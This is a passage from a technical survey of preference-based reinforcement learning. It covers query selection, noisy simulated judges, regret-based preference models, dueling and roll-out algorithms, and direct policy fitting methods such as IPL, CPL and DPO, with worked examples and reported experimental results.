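Ideally, the system would ask the question whose answer would improve the agent most. Finding that question would require predicting the policy that would result from each possible answer, so practical systems instead ask about pairs for which the learned reward is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. In the PEBBLE experiments, asking about uncertain pairs helped with the four-legged robot but not on two simpler tasks.

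Wirth compared four rules for choosing which question to ask and found little difference between them on Acrobot or on balancing a bicycle. On the grid world and the pendulum, the best rule overall was to ask the question expected to change the distribution over reward functions most. Rules based mainly on immediate improvement sometimes got stuck.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why uncertain pairs can make poor queries. A replay buffer can hold behaviour from the start of training, and the reward may be most uncertain about behaviour the agent has long abandoned. Answers about such behaviour improve the reward as a whole but not in the states the current policy visits. In a simple navigation task, Hu and colleagues found that the chosen segments typically lay outside the region where the agent was moving.

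QPA makes three changes to PEBBLE. It draws its questions at random from recent trajectories, typically the last ten. It also takes half of each training batch from those trajectories, so that the Q-function is most accurate where the learned reward is most accurate. Finally, it cuts each pair of compared segments into many pairs of shorter ones and gives them all the original pair's label. This produces more training data but also some false labels, because part of the winning segment may be worse than part of the losing one.

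QPA learned more than PEBBLE from the same number of answers on six locomotion tasks. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer. An on-policy method doesn't have this problem because its recent trajectories all come from roughly the current policy, but it needs far more experience.

Segment length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing two segments helped much more in learning the reward than comparing two single frames. People needed time to understand even a very short segment, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which answering time grew in proportion to segment length.

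### Judges who make mistakes

Most of these experiments used a simulated judge that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less perfect judges. Its basic judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \kappa^{H-t}\big(r^1_t - r^2_t\big)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the length of the segments, $\beta$ sets how consistent the judge is, and a value of $\kappa$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of a segment. The benchmark changes one feature at a time:

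| Judge | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither segment is good enough |
| Equal | Calls two segments equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Remembers the end best, with $\kappa = 0.9$ |

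PEBBLE outperformed the on-policy method in most cases on two locomotion and two manipulation tasks. Both methods did reasonably well with correct labels, but often did poorly with the stochastic judge and the one that makes mistakes. The stochastic judge probably led to worse results because each of its answers contained less information. A wrong model is an unlikely explanation, since this judge follows the model that the reward learner assumes.

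A judge who errs at the same rate on every pair violates the Bradley-Terry model. If that rate is 10%, a fit to repeated comparisons of one pair estimates the reward difference as $\ln 9$, about 2.2, whether the true difference is 3 or 300. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that 10% of answers are random guesses, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$.

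On the four-legged robot, the agent learned more from the imperfect judges who could skip a question or call a tie than from the oracle. A forced choice between two nearly equal segments is technically correct, but it suggests a difference that hardly exists. The B-Pref experiments also compared ways of choosing questions for this robot. Asking about uncertain pairs produced the best agents, even though the judge called more of them ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible was no better than choosing at random. Asking more questions early or late in training, instead of at a steady rate, brought no large gain.

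### Exploration and easier questions, 2025

QPA's questions are relevant to the current policy, but they can't reveal a good trajectory that the agent never tries. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to widen the search without returning to irrelevant questions. To find pairs that people can tell apart, it takes a random sample of segment pairs and keeps those in which the robot's hand moves most, and then those in which the hand moves in the most different directions. It also adds an exploration bonus to the learned reward. The bonus is highest for positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's recent experience, and it shrinks as training goes on.

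They tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks, adding it to both PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which adjusts the reward according to how well the resulting Q-function performs on the preference data. The comparison also includes RUNE, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the learned reward is uncertain. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, with five runs of each.

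| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| RUNE with MRN | 59% | 70% |
| SENIOR with PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| SENIOR with MRN | 88% | 97% |

The gains are large, and the methods that explore did better than those that don't. QPA's average was no higher than PEBBLE's, and it succeeded at unlocking a door 28% of the time, compared with 52% for PEBBLE. Hu and colleagues had found QPA better on that task, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the details of the test. The preferences in these simulations came from a script that never errs, so the results can't show how much people benefit from pairs that are easier to compare. The way pairs are chosen is also specific to robot arms, since in other tasks large movements in different directions don't always make a comparison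 useful.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) address the same problem in *PB²* by training a population of agents. They argue that as a single agent improves on its current reward, its trajectories become more similar, so comparing them provides less information and people judge them less consistently. In PB², one agent maximises the learned reward alone. Each of the others also receives a bonus when a classifier can identify it from the states it visits, but only while its return under the learned reward stays above a set fraction of the first agent's. The judge compares segments from different agents, which behave differently but all do reasonably well under the current reward.

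Driss and colleagues tried to get this variety from an ensemble of reward networks, with each agent maximising a different network, but the networks soon became so similar that the agents explored little more than QPA does. With the classifier's bonus, the population escaped from poor solutions in which single agents remained stuck. It also coped better with a simulated judge that answered inconsistently when two returns were close. However, the system has to train several policies instead of one.

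## Comparisons that already take the future into account

The methods in the last two sections assume that a judge adds up the rewards within a segment and ignores what comes after it. But someone who watches a car speed toward a wall will probably object before the crash. If the judge already considers the future, the answers reflect values or advantages instead of rewards, and the agent may not need TD learning to look ahead.

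### Short-term and long-term action preferences

In a modified version of the two-step example, B gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while A gives −1 immediately, followed by 3 for c or 0 for d. A judge who looks only at immediate effects prefers B to A, and c to d after A. The judge's answers would be the same if c gave 1.5, but A followed by c would then total 0.5 instead of 2, making B the better first choice. Even if the judge's errors revealed the size of each reward difference within a state, the agent still could not compare rewards across states.

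A long-term preference ranks actions by expected return, so it compares their Q-values. If the judge assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, taking the favoured action in every state is optimal. Wirth and colleagues report that earlier studies of human advice found feedback about immediate rewards hard to use.

Chess annotators give long-term judgements when they mark moves on a scale from blunder to excellent and positions by which side is better. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm*, point out that the two kinds of mark measure different things. An excellent move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat, and the player may still be losing after it. Position marks are close to values, and move marks are close to advantages.

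Any such judgement depends on what the agent is expected to do next, as with the choice between A and B in the original two-step example.

### Rolling out each action

Fürnkranz and colleagues let the agent's current policy decide what happens next. The judge sees the result and does not have to forecast it. Their algorithm, preference-based approximate policy iteration, needs a simulator that can start from any state. Each round has five steps:

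1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, try every action several times, following the current policy after it. Each of these simulated runs is a roll-out.
3. Compare the roll-outs for each pair of actions. If one action wins significantly more often, record a preference for it in that state.
4. Train a ranker on these preferences. It has one classifier for each pair of actions, which predicts the better action from the state, and it ranks the actions by the classifiers' votes.
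5. Adopt the policy that takes the top-ranked action in every state, and repeat.

In the two-step example, the algorithm starts from the uniform policy. In the first round, c beats d after A, but A and B each win half of their comparisons, so the algorithm records no preference between them. The new policy chooses c after A. In the second round, every roll-out of A is therefore Ac, and A beats B. As in TD(0), information moves back one step per round, but here the information is a better policy instead of a number.

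The first case study compared this algorithm, which trains a ranker, with an earlier one that trains a classifier to predict the best action. The classifier can learn from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others, which becomes rarer as the number of actions grows. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, with preferences derived from numerical returns. With nine actions, the classifier could use 27% of the sampled states on the pendulum and 15% on the car, while the ranker could use 78% and 54%. With more actions, the ranker's highest success rate stayed about the same, while the classifier's fell. Comparisons were therefore useful even when numerical rewards were available.

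The second case study used the simulated cancer treatment described earlier, in which some pairs of outcomes are incomparable. The algorithm trained on 1,000 simulated patients and compared ten pairs of roll-outs for each pair of doses. On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than four fixed doses and a random one. No random mixture of the fixed doses could match its combination of low toxicity and small tumours. However, these are weak baselines, and the study did not include a learner trained on the numerical reward.

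Repeating the roll-outs in every round takes a lot of computation. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted a preference-based version of Q-learning, the standard TD algorithm for learning the best Q-function. They said they still lacked an equivalent of the Bellman equation that would carry action preferences from one state to another.

### Duels from the last step backwards

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replace the Bellman update with duels between actions. Before doing so, they show that the best policy may not be well defined. Suppose a judge never errs and always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward. Their example has three policies:

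| Policy | Reward | Expected reward | Wins against |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | Z, 52% of the time |
| Y | Always 0.02 | 0.02 | X, 80% of the time |
| Z | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | Y, 60% of the time |

Each policy loses to one of the others, even though the judge ranks individual trajectories perfectly. Z has the highest expected reward but loses to X.

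Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Let $W_s(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the win rate of $\pi_1$ against $\pi_2$ when both start in state $s$. Whenever $\pi_1$ has the higher value there, they require

$$W_s(\pi_1,\pi_2) - \tfrac12 \ \ge\ C_0\big[V^{\pi_1}(s) - V^{\pi_2}(s)\big]$$

for some constant $C_0 > 0$. This holds if the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in reward. It also holds if the environment involves no chance and the judge picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half. It can fail for a Bradley-Terry judge of trajectories, as in the earlier gamble between P and Q.

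Given this assumption and a simulator, the algorithm starts at the last step. In each state, it repeatedly picks two actions, and the judge compares the resulting trajectories. The policy then takes the winning action in that state. The algorithm moves to the step before, where each trajectory begins with one of the competing actions and follows the policy already found for the later steps. In the two-step example, the algorithm first finds that c beats d after A. It then compares A with B, with c fixed as the action after A, so the judge compares Ac with a trajectory worth 1 and prefers Ac 73% of the time.

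A Bellman update computes a value for each action and takes the largest. A duel finds the best action without computing these values, and a roll-out replaces the stored value of the next state. Mistakes can still accumulate, because a duel at one step of the episode depends on the actions chosen for later steps. If the action chosen in each state is within $\epsilon/H$ of the best available, where $H$ is the episode length, the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum.

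With $S$ states, $K$ actions and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the number of comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2 S K}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{S}{\delta}.$$

No algorithm can do better than order $SK/\epsilon^2$, so the gap is about $H^2$. This bound requires a further consistency condition on how strongly policies beat one another.

Without a simulator, the agent must first reach each state where it wants to hold a duel. Xu and colleagues give the agent an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 elsewhere, and train it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (Q-learning in their experiments). The agent therefore uses TD learning to navigate, with a reward the designer knows, and learns the judge's hidden aims from the duels. On a small grid and on random problems with 20 states, this method generally beat two earlier preference-based algorithms,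 though not on the grid when the answers were very noisy.

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, also work backwards. In their algorithm, BSAD, the judge decides which of two batches of trajectories has the higher average reward, as later in *Sign-SZPO*, so they do not need to assume that the best action wins comparisons between single trajectories. Suppose one action yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while the other always yields 1. The first action is worth 1.81 on average but wins only 10% of single comparisons. In batches of seven, it wins 52%.

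BSAD keeps a record of wins for each pair of actions in each state. When one action's win rate is reliably above one half against every other action, that state is settled, and when every state at a step is settled, BSAD moves to the step before. With probability $1-\delta$, it finds the exact optimal policy in at most about

$$\frac{H^3 M S K^3}{(\bar\Delta\, p)^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

episodes. Here $M$ is the batch size, $\bar\Delta$ is the smallest lead over one half that a best action has in a batch duel, and $p$ is the probability of reaching the least accessible state under the policy that reaches it most often. BSAD is model-free, meaning that it does not estimate how the environment moves between states, so its memory grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$.

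A larger batch increases the best action's lead, but each question takes more episodes. The analysis assumes a judge who always identifies the batch with the better average. Zhang and colleagues argue that this should be no harder than judging single trajectories if the batches are not too large, but Zhang and Ying were less confident about large batches a year later.

### Summed reward or regret

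In all these methods, the judge sees how each trajectory ends. A judge who compares short segments does not, and the agent has to guess whether the answer takes the future into account. The usual model of segment preferences assumes that it does not and applies the logistic function to the difference in summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, the amount by which a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones:

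$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t \mathrm{Adv}^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The asterisks mean that the agent behaves optimally after each action. The probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$. In a deterministic environment, a segment's regret equals the value of its first state, minus the rewards collected, minus the value of its last state.

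In the two-step example, with the utility arriving at the end, the two models score one-step segments as follows:

| Segment | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| c after A | 2 | 0 |
| d after A | 0 | 2 |
| c or d after B | 1 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that the judge is indifferent between A and B, while the regret model predicts that the judge prefers A 73% of the time, because the best return is still 2 after A but only 1 after B. The models also disagree when the judge compares choosing c after A with choosing c after B. The summed-reward model favours the first, while the regret model treats them as equal because neither choice was a mistake. The two models agree on complete trajectories from the same start in a deterministic environment.

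In the regret model, luck does not affect regret. Someone who buys a lottery ticket that loses money on average, and wins, has a high reward but positive regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how the experimenter trains them and asks the question.

They prove that unlimited answers following the regret model determine the set of optimal policies, even if the judge never errs, episodes vary in length and the discount factor is unknown. The summed-reward model has no such guarantee, because under it the answers of a judge who never errs do not reveal how much each outcome is worth. For example, a risky action might win some amount or lose 10 with equal probability, while a safe action yields 0. A summed-reward judge gives the same answers whatever the size of the win. A regret judge prefers the risky action if and only if the win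 is more than 10, regardless of whether the action happens to win or lose. The regret model solves the problem of gambles only because it assumes the judge has already worked out which action is better.

The researchers tested the models on people using a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost a small amount on each move. Participants first learned these rewards as sums of money and practised driving. After excluding participants who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

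The average logistic loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person actually gave, against 54% for summed reward. The regret model predicted answers slightly better, but much of the variation in them remains unexplained.

Rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal behaviour more often when data was scarce, at between about 18 and 90 answers. With 180 or more answers, both models always produced it. Some of the pairs had been chosen to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without them. But regret is harder to fit, because every change to the estimated reward can change the best policy and therefore every regret. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a fixed set of policies.

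### An advantage used as a reward

If people judge by regret, a system that assumes they judge by summed reward learns the wrong quantity. The score it learns for each step approximates the optimal advantage, up to a constant, but its reinforcement learning algorithm adds these scores up as if they were rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) find in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this mistake is often harmless.

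With the exact advantage, it is always harmless, like the advantage-based step rewards discussed earlier. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, so the highest possible sum of future advantages is also 0. Used as a reward, the advantage therefore gives

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = \mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a),$$

and the optimal policies are the same for any discount factor. In the two-step example, A scores 0 and B scores $-1$, and adding the best future score of 0 changes neither. This is potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential, and it makes learning easier. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with the advantage as its reward than with the true reward, even when the advantage was an estimate. But an agent that knows the advantage has no need for Q-learning, since it can simply take the highest-scoring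 action in each state.

A learned advantage may not have a maximum of 0 in every state, and adding a constant to every score doesn't affect comparisons of equal-length segments. Suppose each move has a reward of $-1$ and the agent is one step from its goal. Moving to the goal has an advantage of 0. Moving away has an advantage of $-2$, because it adds two steps, and moving back has an advantage of 0. If the fitted scores are all too high by 1.5, the scores for moving away and back add up to $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$. An agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum of scores will go back and forth forever, while one that takes the highest-scoring action will go to the goal, which scores 1.5 against $-0.5$ for moving away.

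The agent's behavior therefore depends on the best total score around a loop, a segment that starts and ends in the same state. The agent avoids finishing if this total is positive and seeks to finish, even when it should continue, if it is negative. Knox and colleagues compared summing the scores with acting on them directly in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loop score correctly predicted which approach did better.

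One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, which removed the difference in these tests. But if the judge's answers reflect summed reward, this correction can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend letting segments continue after the episode ends, with extra steps that earn no reward. This brings the highest score in each state closer to 0 and does not require the designer to choose between the two models, but it does not remove the bias completely.

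The same reasoning gives another interpretation of how developers train language models for conversation. They usually fit a score to comparisons of single responses and then maximise each response's score without adding up scores over later turns. This ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward, but it is correct if people's preferences already take into account where a response will lead, because the score is then an advantage. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so its success does not show which interpretation is right.

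### What the judge believes about the agent

Regret measures an action by what a perfect agent could do afterwards, but the agent in training may never become perfect. In the two-step example, suppose the agent chooses c after A with probability $q$ and cannot improve on this. A is then worth $2q$ and B is worth 1, so a judge should prefer A only if $q$ is above one half. A judge who assumes perfect play will prefer A even if the agent usually chooses d afterwards.

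Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the judge expects the agent to follow. A judge with the ideal belief about that policy gives the answers that lead training to the best policy it can achieve. If the judge's Q-values differ from those under the ideal belief by at most $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable policy's by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The proof assumes one-step segments, a judge who never errs, and a separate table entry for each state.

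The test used a grid with cliffs, where a fixed proportion of the agent's moves were random. The simulated judge assumed a proportion of random moves that was sometimes wrong. The agent learned by contrastive preference learning, which fits a policy directly to regret-based preferences. The table shows the agent's average return.

| Judge's assumption | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
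|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, though at 30% random moves its advantage is within the margin of error. The agent with 10% random moves did best when the judge assumed it made none. Assuming no random moves most clearly harmed the least reliable agent, which learned to walk too close to the cliffs.

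A study tested whether such beliefs affect people's preferences. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated car, one of faster driving and one of more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general, although their written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car's abilities.

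Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges representative examples of the agent's current behaviour before asking for preferences, and updating these examples as training continues. Fürnkranz and colleagues do something similar within each comparison by using roll-outs, which show the judge what the current policy does after the action being compared.

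## Fitting the policy or the Q-function directly to comparisons

Most of the methods so far first learn a reward and then train a policy on it. An agent can skip the first step because the Bellman equation gives a reward from a Q-function as well as a Q-function from a reward. The agent can therefore fit a Q-function, or the policy itself, directly to the comparisons. DPO and contrastive preference learning, which Dandekar and colleagues used in their cliff experiment, both fit the policy.

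### A policy that records the amounts

A policy that always takes the best action reveals little about the Q-function behind it. In the two-step example, it picks Ac whether Ac is worth 1.5 or 3. Methods that fit a policy directly need an objective whose best policy is partly random, with probabilities that depend on the amounts. The usual choice charges the agent for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

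$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Averaged over the policy's actions, the logarithm is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, the penalty amounts to a bonus for acting randomly, as in soft actor-critic.

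Take a single choice first, with a known value $Q(a)$ for each action. The objective splits into two parts:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[Q(a) - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right] = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the choice is worth $\lambda \ln Z$. Applying this in every state gives the soft Bellman equations:

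$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')], \qquad V^*(s) = \lambda \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

They differ from the ordinary Bellman optimality equation only in replacing the maximum over actions with a smoothed version, which approaches the maximum as $\lambda$ shrinks. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\lambda \ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

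The right-hand side is an advantage, so the optimal policy's log-probabilities determine its advantages. The table shows the calculation for the two-step example, with the utility received at the end, a uniform reference policy, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Step | Soft Q-value | Soft value of the state | Optimal probability | Log ratio to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 1.24 | 0.607 | 0.19 |
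| B | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.393 | −0.24 |
| c after A | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.881 | 0.57 |
| d after A | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.119 | −1.43 |
| c or d after B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.00 |

The policy picks Ac with probability $0.607 \times 0.881 = 0.534$ and Ad with probability 0.072. The log ratios add up to 0.76 for Ac and $-1.24$ for Ad, and their difference of 2 is the gap in latent utility. But the agent picks the best trajectory only about half the time. At $\lambda = 0.2$, it would do so 98.7% of the time.

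### Inverse preference learning

Solving the first soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, prove that for a fixed policy and $\gamma < 1$, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. Their method, IPL, therefore has no reward network. It substitutes the expression above into the Bradley-Terry loss and adds a penalty on the squared rewards:

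$$L(Q) = -\sum_i \ln\sigma\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_t \hat r(s_t^-,a_t^-)\right) + c \sum_{s,a} \hat r(s,a)^2.$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts $Q$ to lower this loss, and the second moves $V$ toward the value that the new $Q$ implies, using the update rule from any off-policy TD algorithm. The policy then learns to imitate actions in the data, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds the value of the state. IPL removes one of the learned quantities but still needs TD learning, since it bootstraps $V$ from the same Q-function that the agent is fitting.

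The squared penalty is essential because adding a constant to every reward does not change comparisons between segments of equal length. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising every reward by 1 raises every Q-value in an endless task by 100, so without the penalty the estimates may never settle. In the two-step example, a very small penalty selects the rewards $+1$ for c after A, $-1$ for d after A and 0 elsewhere. The soft Q-values at the start are then 0.43 for A and 0 for B, which give the same probabilities as in the table.

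Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with a system that learns a separate reward and then runs the same offline TD algorithm, implicit Q-learning. They used eight datasets of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. IPL scored higher than the other system or within 5% of it on six datasets, but on one hopping dataset it scored 75 and the other system scored 103. IPL's scores varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the other system. IPL also beat a transformer-based reward model with more than ten times as many parameters on five of the eight datasets. Removing the squared penalty reduced IPL's score on another hopping dataset from 74 to 10.

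The main weakness was instability. Performance often peaked before training ended. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to the Q-function having to match the preferences and support a changing policy at the same time.

### Contrastive preference learning

If judges compare regret, an agent can do without the Q-function too. The regret model scores a segment by its optimal advantages, and the optimal policy's log-probabilities are those advantages divided by $\lambda$. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, make this substitution. With the randomness bonus in place of a reference policy, their method, CPL, minimises

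$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \ln\sigma\left(\lambda\sum_t \gamma^t \ln\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \lambda\sum_t \gamma^t \ln\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right).$$

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) is ordinary supervised learning. It doesn't use next states, value estimates or samples from the policy, so it avoids the noise of policy gradients and the feedback of errors in TD learning. It also avoids the loops that a learned advantage can create, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one in each state, so the scores of all actions there cannot be too high at once. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL learns the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model.

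CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using segments from policies that succeeded about half the time. A fully trained agent supplied the regret-based labels. With sparse labels (one comparison for every two segments) and direct access to the robot's state, CPL beat the earlier methods on five tasks. With the same sparse labels but images instead of state, CPL and implicit Q-learning on a learned reward did about equally well on most tasks. CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for implicit Q-learning. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

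CPL's lead was larger when the labels covered every possible pair, but for 2,500 segments that takes about three million comparisons. With real human labels, the results were mixed. On one hopping dataset, CPL scored 109 and the transformer-based reward model 87, but on a walking dataset CPL scored 48 and the reward model 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging regret. CPL also had some help from reward-style modelling in these tests, because a separate network first learned to predict the person's choices between whole segments and then labelled many more pairs.

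An AI judge can supply the extra labels instead. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to compare segments after showing it three images from each and a description of the task. CPL trained on 10,000 of Gemini's answers succeeded 70% of the time, averaged over four robot-arm tasks. A method that learned a reward from Gemini's preferences succeeded 62% of the time, and plain imitation 52%. CPL reached 78% with correct labels, and most of the difference came from two tasks, sweeping a puck into a hole and opening a door. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the CPL loss to learn safe policies from fixed data.

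### DPO and its reading as a Q-function

DPO applies the same idea to language models and treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimal policy for a prompt $x$ and solve for the reward of a response $y$:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\ln Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry model:

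$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \ln\sigma\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step size is proportional to the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong answer to the comparison, as in fitting a reward. Without this weighting, the language model degenerated. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO on a learned reward, and it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

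Both Hejna papers derive DPO as a special case. In a one-step problem there is no next state, so IPL's reward is the Q-value. CPL with a reference policy becomes DPO when segments are one step long and start in the same state.

A language model, however, writes one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, therefore treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Appending a token has a certain result, so with $\gamma = 1$ the reward of a token is

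$$r(s_t,a_t) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward is the sum of the log ratios plus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value also cancels when both responses have the same prompt. The result is the DPO loss again, since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The training algorithm is unchanged, but each token's log ratio can now be interpreted as the token's advantage. The logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, are a soft Q-function up to a constant in each state.

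This also determines how the total divides among the steps, which cannot be determined from comparisons of whole trajectories alone. In the two-step example, DPO gives 0.19 to A and 0.57 to c because the probabilities in each state must sum to one.

To test credit assignment, Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. A DPO-trained model's log ratios changed mainly at the altered words and stayed almost the same for most of the others. This is suggestive, but the evidence is only a few examples, with no measured error rate.

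Search gave more systematic evidence. If log-probabilities are advantages, searching for a more probable response is the same as planning with a value function. Keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries far too long and lowered the win rate, so a stronger search exploited errors in the implicit reward, just as it would with an explicit reward.

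The Q-function reading also explains why DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. The log ratio, averaged over the reference policy, equals minus the relative entropy between the reference and the trained policy, so it must be negative once training changes the policy. In the two-step example, this average is $-0.24$, and the probability of Bc falls from 0.25 to 0.20 even though the judge prefers Bc to Ad 73% of the time. Developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses, so the log-probability of those responses should fall on average.

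### When actions have uncertain results

The cancellation of intermediate values fails when the environment involves chance. The reward depends on the expected value of the next state, but a trajectory contains only the state that actually occurred. With $\gamma = 1$, the total reward becomes

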